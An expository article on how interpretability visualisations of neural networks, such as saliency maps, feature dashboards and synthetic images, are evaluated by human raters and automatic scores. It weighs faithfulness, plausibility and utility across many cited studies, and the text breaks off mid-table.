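# Evaluating interpretability visualisations with human raters

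## What interpretability visualisations show and what a good one would do

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A photograph or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the list it receives, and a label or a next word comes out. Numbers called weights govern these transformations. A large network has billions of them, set by an automatic training process rather than by programmers. Researchers can read every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers that a particular input produces) and still be unable to explain why the network labelled a particular photograph as a cat. Interpretability is the field that tries to answer such questions.

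Much of what interpretability research produces is visual. An interpretability visualisation turns some of a network's internal numbers into an image, highlighted text or a chart, so that a person can form an idea of what the network responds to or why it gave a certain output. It often shows a single unit whose activation researchers can measure. A unit can be a neuron, a channel (a bank of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) or a direction (a fixed weighted mix of neurons). The practice is about as old as modern deep learning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to 2014 work in which Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones.

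### The main kinds of picture

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input that marks the parts an algorithm rates as important to the output. When a classifier labels a photograph of a bird, for example, the popular algorithm Grad-CAM finds which areas in the network's last convolutional layer contributed most to the predicted class. It then colours those areas of the photograph warm and the rest cold. Other algorithms produce quite different maps of the same decision. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME and Guided Backpropagation. LIME alters the image, tracks how the output changes and cuts out whole sections to show as important. Guided Backpropagation produces maps that look like drawings of edges.

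Attention maps are used mostly for language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on every other token. The map shows these weights as a grid. Barez and colleagues use the example of a head that researchers have labelled a "previous-token copier". In its map, the bright cells would be one step off the diagonal, because each token draws on the one before it. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether such weights explain a model's output.

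Feature visualisation uses a synthetic image instead of a real input. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the image's pixels to raise the activation of one unit, under constraints that keep the image from turning into noise. For a unit that responds to dog snouts, the result might be many snouts at various angles. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented both this kind of image and the saliency map, and distinguished the synthetic image, which depicts a class in general, from the saliency map, which is specific to one photograph.

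Exemplars are simpler, since researchers just run a large dataset through the network and show the inputs that activated a unit most. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) shows exemplars for one unit inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, as snippets of text with orange shading on the tokens where activation was strongest. One snippet describes a park, another describes a drive to arrive somewhere before sunset, and a third is a scrap of dialogue, but all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

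A concept cluster groups many internal representations instead of describing a single unit. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) collected the activations that BERT, an older language model, produced for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text. An algorithm then sorted these activations into 1,000 groups by similarity. They drew groups as word clouds in which a word's size reflects its frequency. One cloud consists of places in Germany. Two others contain only decimal numbers and look much alike. Because word clouds leave out the context that shaped the groups, readers need the source sentences to tell that one group holds percentages and the other sums of money.

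The most elaborate of these displays is the dashboard for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. Researchers train an SAE, a second network, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. The training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Each feature then needs a description, and the public website Neuronpedia supplies a page for each. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* lists the contents: activation statistics, the strongest exemplars, the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses, an explanation by a language model, and a box where visitors can test their own text. The site now offers a search over 50 million such units.

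These panels need not agree. On one Neuronpedia page the automatic label is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", while the most promoted words are "typical", "example" and "sample". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates descriptions of what causes a component to activate from descriptions of what happens afterwards. The label and the promoted words may be compatible, because the label is based on exemplars, which bear on the cause, while the promoted words bear on the effect. But the label could also be wrong, and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell.

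### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

People who call a visualisation good may mean at least three things. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible it looks to a person. Utility is how much it improves someone's performance on a task, compared with not having it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

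Guided Backpropagation is the standard example of a method whose heatmaps look right but are unfaithful. The ordinary gradient method measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would move the score for a class, and its maps are speckled and hard to read. Guided Backpropagation computes nearly the same thing but discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which makes its maps crisp. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this crispness depended on what the network had learned. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output end, until nothing learned remained. The plain gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still outlined the bird. An edge detector, which uses no network,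 produced very similar pictures.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map approximates the input image, whichever class it is computed for. They saw the same behaviour in a trained network, where the map for a photograph of a tabby cat barely changed when they computed it for other classes picked at random. The map looks like a cat because it is roughly a copy of the photograph.

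*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomisation test has confounding factors, and constructs tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation fare equally well under a modified version of the test. This weakens any general ranking of the two methods. But a viewer still could not have used the junco map to tell a trained network from a random one.

A visualisation can also be useful without being faithful, though this is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. A user would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted commas and would make better decisions as a result, yet every heatmap would misrepresent what drove the output. Better decisions therefore show that the visualisation carries useful information about when to rely on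 the model, but that information may have nothing to do with the reasons the visualisation appears to give.

### No answer key

Researchers cannot check a visualisation of a large network against the truth, because nobody has a verified account of what the network computes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) point out in *HIVE* that researchers do not know which regions of an image were responsible for a prediction, so automatic metrics for heatmaps rely on proxies, such as the effect of deleting the highlighted region. Templeton and colleagues write that they "lack a gold-standard method" for judging the quality of a sparse autoencoder, and use its training loss instead. Barez and colleagues recommend building small networks with known mechanisms, which could provide a partial check, but leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all. Researchers can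 describe the same circuit at several levels of abstraction, and the choice of level depends partly on what they want to know.

Even with a complete key, a visualisation may not be understandable to its readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and what is understandable depends on the person. A dashboard that an interpretability researcher reads at a glance may mean nothing to a radiologist, and the only way to find out is to show it to one. This is part of why automatic scores fall short.

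People are poor judges of whether a visualisation is faithful to the model, because they readily find meaning in what they are shown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that exemplars often suggest a plausible explanation even for directions that researchers picked arbitrarily, and that annotators gave the same direction in BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the exemplars came from. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation would not need the interpretation.

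That argument looks decisive against a study that shows raters a heatmap and asks whether it seems right. It has less force where raters use the picture to predict something the experimenter can check by running the network, such as which of two images will activate a unit more or which label the model will give. There is still no answer key for the mechanism, and success at such a task does not prove that the picture shows it, as the punctuation example makes clear. But the raters' score then depends on the model as well as on their taste.

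### Three ways to evaluate

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without an explanation. This is the most direct test of what matters, but it takes a lot of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task.

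Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. In a forced-choice trial, raters must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as which of two explanations is better. Raters might also be given an input and an explanation and asked to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the intruder test, in which a rater finds the item that does not belong to a group, as a relative of forward simulation. Most rater studies in this field are human-grounded, and their main weakness is that simplifying a task to make it easy to run can remove whatever made the real one hard.

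Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses, and measures it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once human studies have validated the class of model or the property. An automatic score therefore relies on earlier experiments with people, and it lacks that support if nobody ran them.

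### Terms for reading a rater study

Testing whether a visualisation helps people requires a control condition in which they work without it. If people correctly predict a model's output 70% of the time with a heatmap, we can't tell whether the heatmap helped until we know how often they are correct without it. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. Some studies add a placebo, a randomly generated explanation, to detect improvements that come from just having something to look at.

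Blinding means hiding information from raters that could bias their answers, especially which method produced the visualisation. A related precaution is to withhold clues that would let them solve the task without the visualisation. Kim and colleagues hid the class names from participants, who could otherwise have recognised the object in the photograph and ignored the explanation.

The chance level is the score a rater would get without information from the visualisation. In a forced choice among four equally likely options, it is 25%. Participants scored 40% on one such task from Kim and colleagues, which is a modest success. On a two-option task, the same score would be below the chance level of 50%.

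A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the sample was small. Researchers usually report the 95% interval, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. If raters answer 40 of 100 independent four-option trials correctly, the interval is about 30% to 50%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing. If they answer 8 of 20 correctly, the score is still 40%, but the interval is roughly 19% to 61%, so guessing could still explain the result. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 1,000 answers from ten raters give a less precise estimate than one answer from each of 1,000 raters.

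Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge whether clusters are meaningful, and each says yes half the time. By chance, they would both say yes to 25% of clusters and both say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. If both raters instead say yes to nine clusters in ten, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

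Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss's is for more. Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators judge 279 of the BERT clusters and reported a Fleiss kappa of 0.61 on whether a cluster was meaningful, and 0.64 on whether two neighbouring clusters made sense together. A common convention calls values in this range "substantial". In the final tally, 87% of the clusters counted as meaningful. If each annotator said yes about that often, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of around 91%. The annotators agreed that the words belonged together in some way a person could name, but their agreement doesn't show whether BERT uses that grouping, which is a question about faithfulness.

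## Why automatic scores do not replace human judgement

Three annotators could review 279 BERT clusters, but nobody could review all 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, or repeat a human study every time someone adjusts a heatmap algorithm. Most researchers therefore rely on automatic scores, which need only the network, some data and often a language model as judge. These scores are easier to run and repeat than human studies, but each one measures something narrower than the quality of a visualisation, and studies that compare them with human results often find poor agreement.

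### Scores for saliency maps

The deletion score tests whether a heatmap highlights the pixels that mattered to the network's classification. A program blacks out the pixels of a photograph a few at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and records the network's probability for the original class after each step. If the heatmap is right, the probability drops sharply early on, so a low score is good. The insertion score instead starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

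Both scores are meant to measure faithfulness, but a photograph full of blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the missing pixels held the evidence. The two scores can also rank methods differently. When Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score.

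The pointing game measures localisation, which is how well a heatmap matches the place where people say the object is. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the version that Kares and colleagues used calculates what fraction of the heatmap's total intensity falls inside the box. This score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) describes a network that recognises a basketball by the court around it. An accurate heatmap for that network would highlight the court and get a low score, even though it would reveal the flaw that a developer needs to know about.

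Randomisation checks, such as the one Adebayo and colleagues ran on the junco photograph, test whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. A researcher can score this by computing the similarity between the trained network's map and the map from a network with random weights. High similarity is strong evidence against the heatmap, but low similarity doesn't show that it is accurate, since a map can change completely with the weights and still misrepresent both networks.

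### Scores for SAE features

Automatic scores for SAE features usually rate the explanation, a short text label that a language model writes from the exemplars. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) defines three common tests. In each, a scorer, usually another language model, uses the label to predict the feature's behaviour on text with known activations.

- **Simulation:** the scorer guesses how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the true activations, pooled over all the passages. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 for guesses that carry no information.
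- **Detection:** the scorer sees a passage without any marks and says whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the label. In half of the logic of the test the marks are real, because they sit where the feature fired. In the other passages the feature never fired, and the software puts marks on arbitrary tokens.

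Fuzzing results are usually given as balanced accuracy, which averages how often the scorer accepts passages where the feature fired and how often it rejects passages where the feature did not fire. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

All three tests measure how well a label predicts when a feature activates. They do not measure what the activation does to the model's output, and Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which explanations with high simulation scores missed a unit's causal role. The tests also cover only the label, which is one panel of the dashboard. A reader who studies the exemplars and ignores the label may understand the feature better or worse than the score suggests.

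Other scores assess the SAE directly, without using the label. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) put several of these through their own randomisation check, using two sets of photographs and SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, hardly distinguished the three. It was designed for single features, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, so averaging it over a whole SAE may be unfair. A score for how well the SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original representation was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The scores that did pass the check depended on human annotations. One measures how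 well features match annotated attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and another measures whether the matched features respond when a photograph is edited to change only that attribute.

### The same heatmaps scored with and without people

Biessmann and Refiano ran one of the few experiments that gave people and a network the same test. They described it in 2019 and, more briefly, in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021). The set-up and results match so closely that the two papers should count as one study. The experiment used ten photographs of faces, five happy and five angry, and an open-source network for recognising emotions. Three algorithms ranked the pixels of each face: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among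 the pixels.

The experimenters then showed only the top-ranked pixels, increasing from 5% of the image to 60% in ten steps. At each step, 62 crowdworkers chose happy, angry or "I don't know", and each person judged 300 images in total. The network classified the same masked faces.

People's answers gave a clear ranking of the methods. They were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and least accurate with the plain gradient. The differences between methods were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's answers gave no consistent ranking, and at some mask sizes the plain gradient ranked first. The full title of the 2021 paper says that metrics with and without people "Are Not Correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano compared ranks and reported no correlation coefficient. A coefficient based on three methods and ten faces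 would not have meant much.

The network was also weak. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.59 on a two-way choice. It did better with about 30% of the pixels showing than on whole faces. An unstable classifier will produce an unstable ranking of heatmaps, so the lack of agreement between the automatic scores and human judgement may be partly noise.

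A deeper problem with treating the human ranking as correct is that the crowdworkers had to recognise an emotion, not predict the network's output. A mask that leaves the outlines of a face visible makes the emotion easy to recognise, and Guided Backpropagation produces outlines even for a network with random weights. It could therefore have ranked first because it showed people a better sketch of the face. Biessmann and Refiano also found that when the network was wrong, raters tended to give the same wrong answer more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other two methods, which they interpreted as harmful over-reliance on the algorithm. Either way, the experiment shows that a deletion-style score does not predict how recognisable a masked image is to people, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests.

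Kares and colleagues chose a task closer to what heatmaps are for. Each of their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps from only one algorithm. For each of 12 classes of image, participants studied three photographs with their heatmaps, estimated how often the network classifies that class correctly, and predicted its success on six further photographs. The experimenters could check both answers against known correct values.

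| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores in the study, but participants estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. The differences in how well participants did were small. Grad-CAM's advantage over Guided Backpropagation was 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2), and on single photographs the difference between the two could be due to chance. Participants' satisfaction and trust did not differ between the groups. The study had no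 group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three algorithms but cannot show that any of them helped.

The researchers then tested whether, within each algorithm, maps with better scores went with better estimates. They ran 21 tests, covering seven scores for each of three algorithms. Twelve results were statistically significant, but by their count, better scores went with worse estimates in seven of those. For example, heatmaps that changed more when the photograph was slightly altered went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME, although stability is supposed to be desirable. Deletion and the pointing game did best, each showing the expected association for two algorithms and no clear association for the third. The tests used only 12 image classes, so one class that is both easy to judge and easy to highlight neatly can create an association by itself. The statistical models accounted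 for differences between participants but not between classes.

Earlier results are consistent with this. According to Kares and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that localisation scores are a poor guide to how well people judge a prediction with a heatmap's help, and Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are a poor guide to how well people anticipate a classifier. The faithfulness scores may still be correct, because a heatmap can be faithful but too hard to read. Automatic scores and human results measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

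### The case for automation

Human experiments are expensive as well as slow. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of one large study of image-model units at $12,000. In that study's forced-choice task, people saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the person with a simple program. It compares each new image with the nine strongest exemplars, using a similarity measure built from another image network, and picks the new image that has the closest match among them.

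Klindt and colleagues then measured how well the program reproduced people's choices, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones. This is understandable, because early units respond to colours and textures, for which visual similarity is mostly what matters, while later units can respond to things that belong together without looking alike. For this reason, the researchers confined the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

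Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed the idea into the Machine Interpretability Score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The score also uses image similarity to predict how well people would do at the forced-choice task. They validated it against human answers before applying it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, far more than a human study could cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this order, with human experiments first and the automatic score afterwards. Because the score predicts performance on the forced-choice task, it misses anything that task fails to capture.

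For language models, the substitute for human raters is an LLM judge, and two 2026 papers report that it agrees closely with people. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs and uses GPT-5-mini to score the features by detection. As a check, three annotators did the whole task themselves for 30 features. Each annotator read the exemplars, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and used it to predict whether the feature would activate on each of 15 new snippets. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time.

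That figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so it overstates how well the judge matches people if the features are inactive on most of the snippets. A harder test is whether people and the model rank the features similarly. The average correlation on that test was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators, which means that one set of scores accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. That may be good enough for comparing the averages of two large SAEs, but it seems unreliable for deciding whether to believe one particular dashboard.

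*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5. Two people rated 40 of the same features without seeing the model's scores or each other's. When a 4 or 5 counted as a pass, the model agreed with one rater on 95.0% of features and with the other on 92.5%. The raters agreed with each other well beyond chance (kappa 0.83).

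The sample is small, though, and 38 agreements out of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 99%. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who knew what the scale was supposed to measure. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model score a larger set of features using the same evidence and scoring rules, the two models agreed on only 80.4% of pass decisions.

Both papers make a reasonable case that a language model can replace a person in a particular test, but neither checks whether the test is valid. If a person and a model can both pass it for reasons unrelated to the explanation, their results will agree, and that agreement will wrongly appear to validate the test.

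### Passing the test without reading the explanation

Chen found that this can happen with fuzzing. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. A typical run has twenty snippets on which the feature fired and five on which it did not. The software had cut the snippets to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating snippets.

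This makes it possible to answer without using the explanation or the text, by saying yes if the ninth token has a mark and no otherwise. This strategy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored.

The comparison is less certain than it looks because the stored runs do not record which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. This matters little for activating snippets, where the stored activations determine the marks. For the other snippets, the positions depend on a random seed, and under the inferred version the same seed puts the marks in the same places every time, almost never in the centre. When Chen assumed random positions instead, the strategy's balanced accuracy fell to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the strategy beat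 the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Another shortcut avoids the problem of positions by using only the number of marks. The code puts more marks on non-activating snippets than on activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9, because it uses a looser threshold to decide how many to place. A rule based on this count alone reached 0.969. It still relies on the reconstructed code, but not on the seed.

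These results do not prove that the language models cheated. A scorer could in principle have picked up on the ninth token, but in the 16 cases for each model where that cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models mostly got the answer right. That is too few cases to settle the matter, and Chen leaves open whether the models used the number of marks. Still, a rule that ignores the explanation can score 0.979, so a language model's 0.838 is not by itself evidence that the explanation is good.

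Simulation has the same weakness on these snippets. Predicting activation only on the centre token gave a correlation of about 0.72 with the true activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, reached 0.478 even when given the explanations.

To remove the cue, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position, and tested Jev on 49 features. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. The best guess based on position alone scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the explanations contain information about when the features fire, and a scorer can use it, but the correlation without the cue is much lower than the one from the stored snippets.

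Earlier comparisons may still hold despite the lower figure. Jev's scores ranked the 49 features similarly on both sets of text, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the cue changed the order. The two sets also differed in length and composition, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. The evidence comes from one SAE on one small, old model. The existing scores may be good enough for telling which of two features has the better label, but a score of 0.84 does not mean that a label is mostly right.

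Chen proposes that researchers publish each score beside a baseline, the best score that any rule that ignores the explanations gets on the same items. Under this proposal, researchers should treat a score as evidence about the explanation only if it is above the baseline and shuffling the explanations lowers it to the baseline or below. This is the automatic counterpart of the control condition in a human study. Human studies need the same care with their materials, because a rater who works through hundreds of snippets with the answer always in the middle could learn to look at the middle.

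### Whether interpretable features are better for steering

Even a sound interpretability score would not show whether high-scoring features are more useful. One use of SAE features is steering, in which an engineer adds a feature's direction to the network's activations as it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score came from a detection test with an LLM judge. For the steering score, an LLM judge rated whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and failure on any one of these lowered the score.

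Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two scores rank every pair of SAEs in the same order. It is 1 if the orders always match, −1 if they never do, and around 0 if there is no relation. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features per token and disappeared among those with the most, though each of those groups had only 15 SAEs.

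Many SAE features barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confidently the model predicts its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. The improvement had no clear relation to interpretability (tau = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067), so a high interpretability score does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from better selection. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that interpretability stops mattering, or even hurts, among the features that steer best. Their test does not quite show this, because it compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain instead of its final steering score, and an SAE that started badly has more room to gain.

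No people took part in either score, so the study does not show whether readable features help an engineer choose what to steer. A plausible reason for the weak link is that detection concerns the text that makes a feature fire, while steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Liu and colleagues found that among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had an output meaning that differed from the input meaning, such as a feature that fires on cats and promotes words like "cute". The exact share is uncertain, because a language model classified the features, and the two human raters who did the same task agreed on only 70% of their sample. If the figure is even roughly right, a label that predicts very well when a feature fires can still mislead people about what turning it up will do.

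## Studies that ask raters to score a visualisation

The simplest way to involve people is to show them a visualisation and ask for a score. In some studies, raters score clarity, meaning whether a picture or a set of exemplars suggests a single concept. In others, they score fit, meaning whether a given label describes what they see. Both kinds of score are quick to collect and need no ground truth. However, they measure plausibility, and learning anything about the network from them takes more care than the design suggests.

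### Yes, no and maybe

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of how well the units of an image network match human concepts. Its algorithm labels units automatically, using a dataset in which people had marked over a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the algorithm keeps the places where activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the pixels of each concept. The score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label if that score is above 4%.

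That is a lenient standard, so crowdworkers checked the labels. They saw the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the relevant patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. For comparison, raters also judged phrases that people had written for the same units in an earlier study.

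In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset had too few colour and texture concepts to describe what those units respond to. The 91% makes the 71% much easier to interpret, since it is how often raters accepted a phrase that a person chose with care. However, the percentages cover only units whose human-written label had already satisfied a first group of raters, which excludes 62 of the 256 units in the last layer. If none of those had a good automatic label either, the 71% would fall to 54%.

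In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked expert raters about clarity instead, to compare two kinds of SAE. A standard SAE decides which features are active and how strongly in a single step, while their Gated SAE separates the two decisions. The Gated SAE did clearly better on automatic scores, often needing only half as many active features for a similarly accurate reconstruction. They used the expert ratings to test separately whether its features were easier to understand.

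Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters looked at each feature's dashboard without knowing which kind of SAE or which layer the feature came from. They wrote an explanation if they could find one, then marked the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable. The blinding was incomplete for Gemma's attention features. Because of a debugging problem, raters scored these separately and so knew which part of the network they came from.

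The analysis paired each gated feature with a standard one from the same place in the same model, judged by the same rater. Pairing limits the effect of differences in strictness between raters, because a strict rater lowers both scores in a pair. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided p-value was 0.060, so a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if gated features were no more interpretable than standard ones. The interval for each model on its own included zero.

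Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two kinds were comparable, which seems right. Even the top of the interval is only about a quarter of the step from "no" to "maybe", so a large advantage is unlikely. A weakness is that only one person rated each feature, so the data cannot show whether a second expert would have given the same answer.

### Scoring synthetic images

Feature visualisations seem well suited to rating, because people often cannot tell what images from older methods show. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) developed a method that adjusts an image until the activations it causes inside the network are distributed like those from real photographs, instead of simply pushing a unit's activation as high as possible. The photographs come from the unit's class if the unit is in the output layer, and are crops of photographs that strongly activate the unit if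 it is deeper inside the network.

They tested the images on 58 volunteers, who did three tasks:

- **Match to a word:** participants read the name of a class and scored from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it.
- **Match to photographs:** participants saw real crops that strongly activate an inner unit and scored how well each synthetic image matched them.
- **Free description:** participants saw a synthetic image without a label and typed what they thought it showed. A text model then measured how close in meaning the answer was to the true class.

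VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the two scoring tasks, raters gave a 4 or 5 to about ten times as many images from VITAL as from the other methods. In the free-description task, the median similarity between the descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

The tasks are not equally convincing. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the first one gives the answer away, since someone who has just read "zebra" will look for stripes. The match to photographs comes close to testing whether VITAL achieved its own objective, because VITAL optimises its images to resemble strongly activating crops, as the network processes them, and participants scored the resemblance to crops of the same kind. Free description is the least open to suggestion, and each participant saw a given class through only one method, so they could not reuse an answer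 from another method's clearer image. But it covered only output units, where researchers already know what the unit should respond to.

A second study, with 42 participants, used a forced-choice test with checkable answers, and the methods differed much less than they had in the ratings. For inner units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with the established method MACO and 87% with an older method. For output units, they were right every time with both VITAL and a rival method, DeepInversion. Scores this close to 100% may mean that the test was too easy to separate the methods.

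*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) reports a blinded pilot study of 100 SAE features from the vision model DINOv3. The study compared three ways of making images that activate a feature. MACO optimises an image directly. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, uses no prompt and steers the generator at each step with the feature's activation.

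Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated the results. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear it was. A score of 1 meant that they could not really see a shared concept, and 4 meant that it was very clear. These are the average scores:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
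|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
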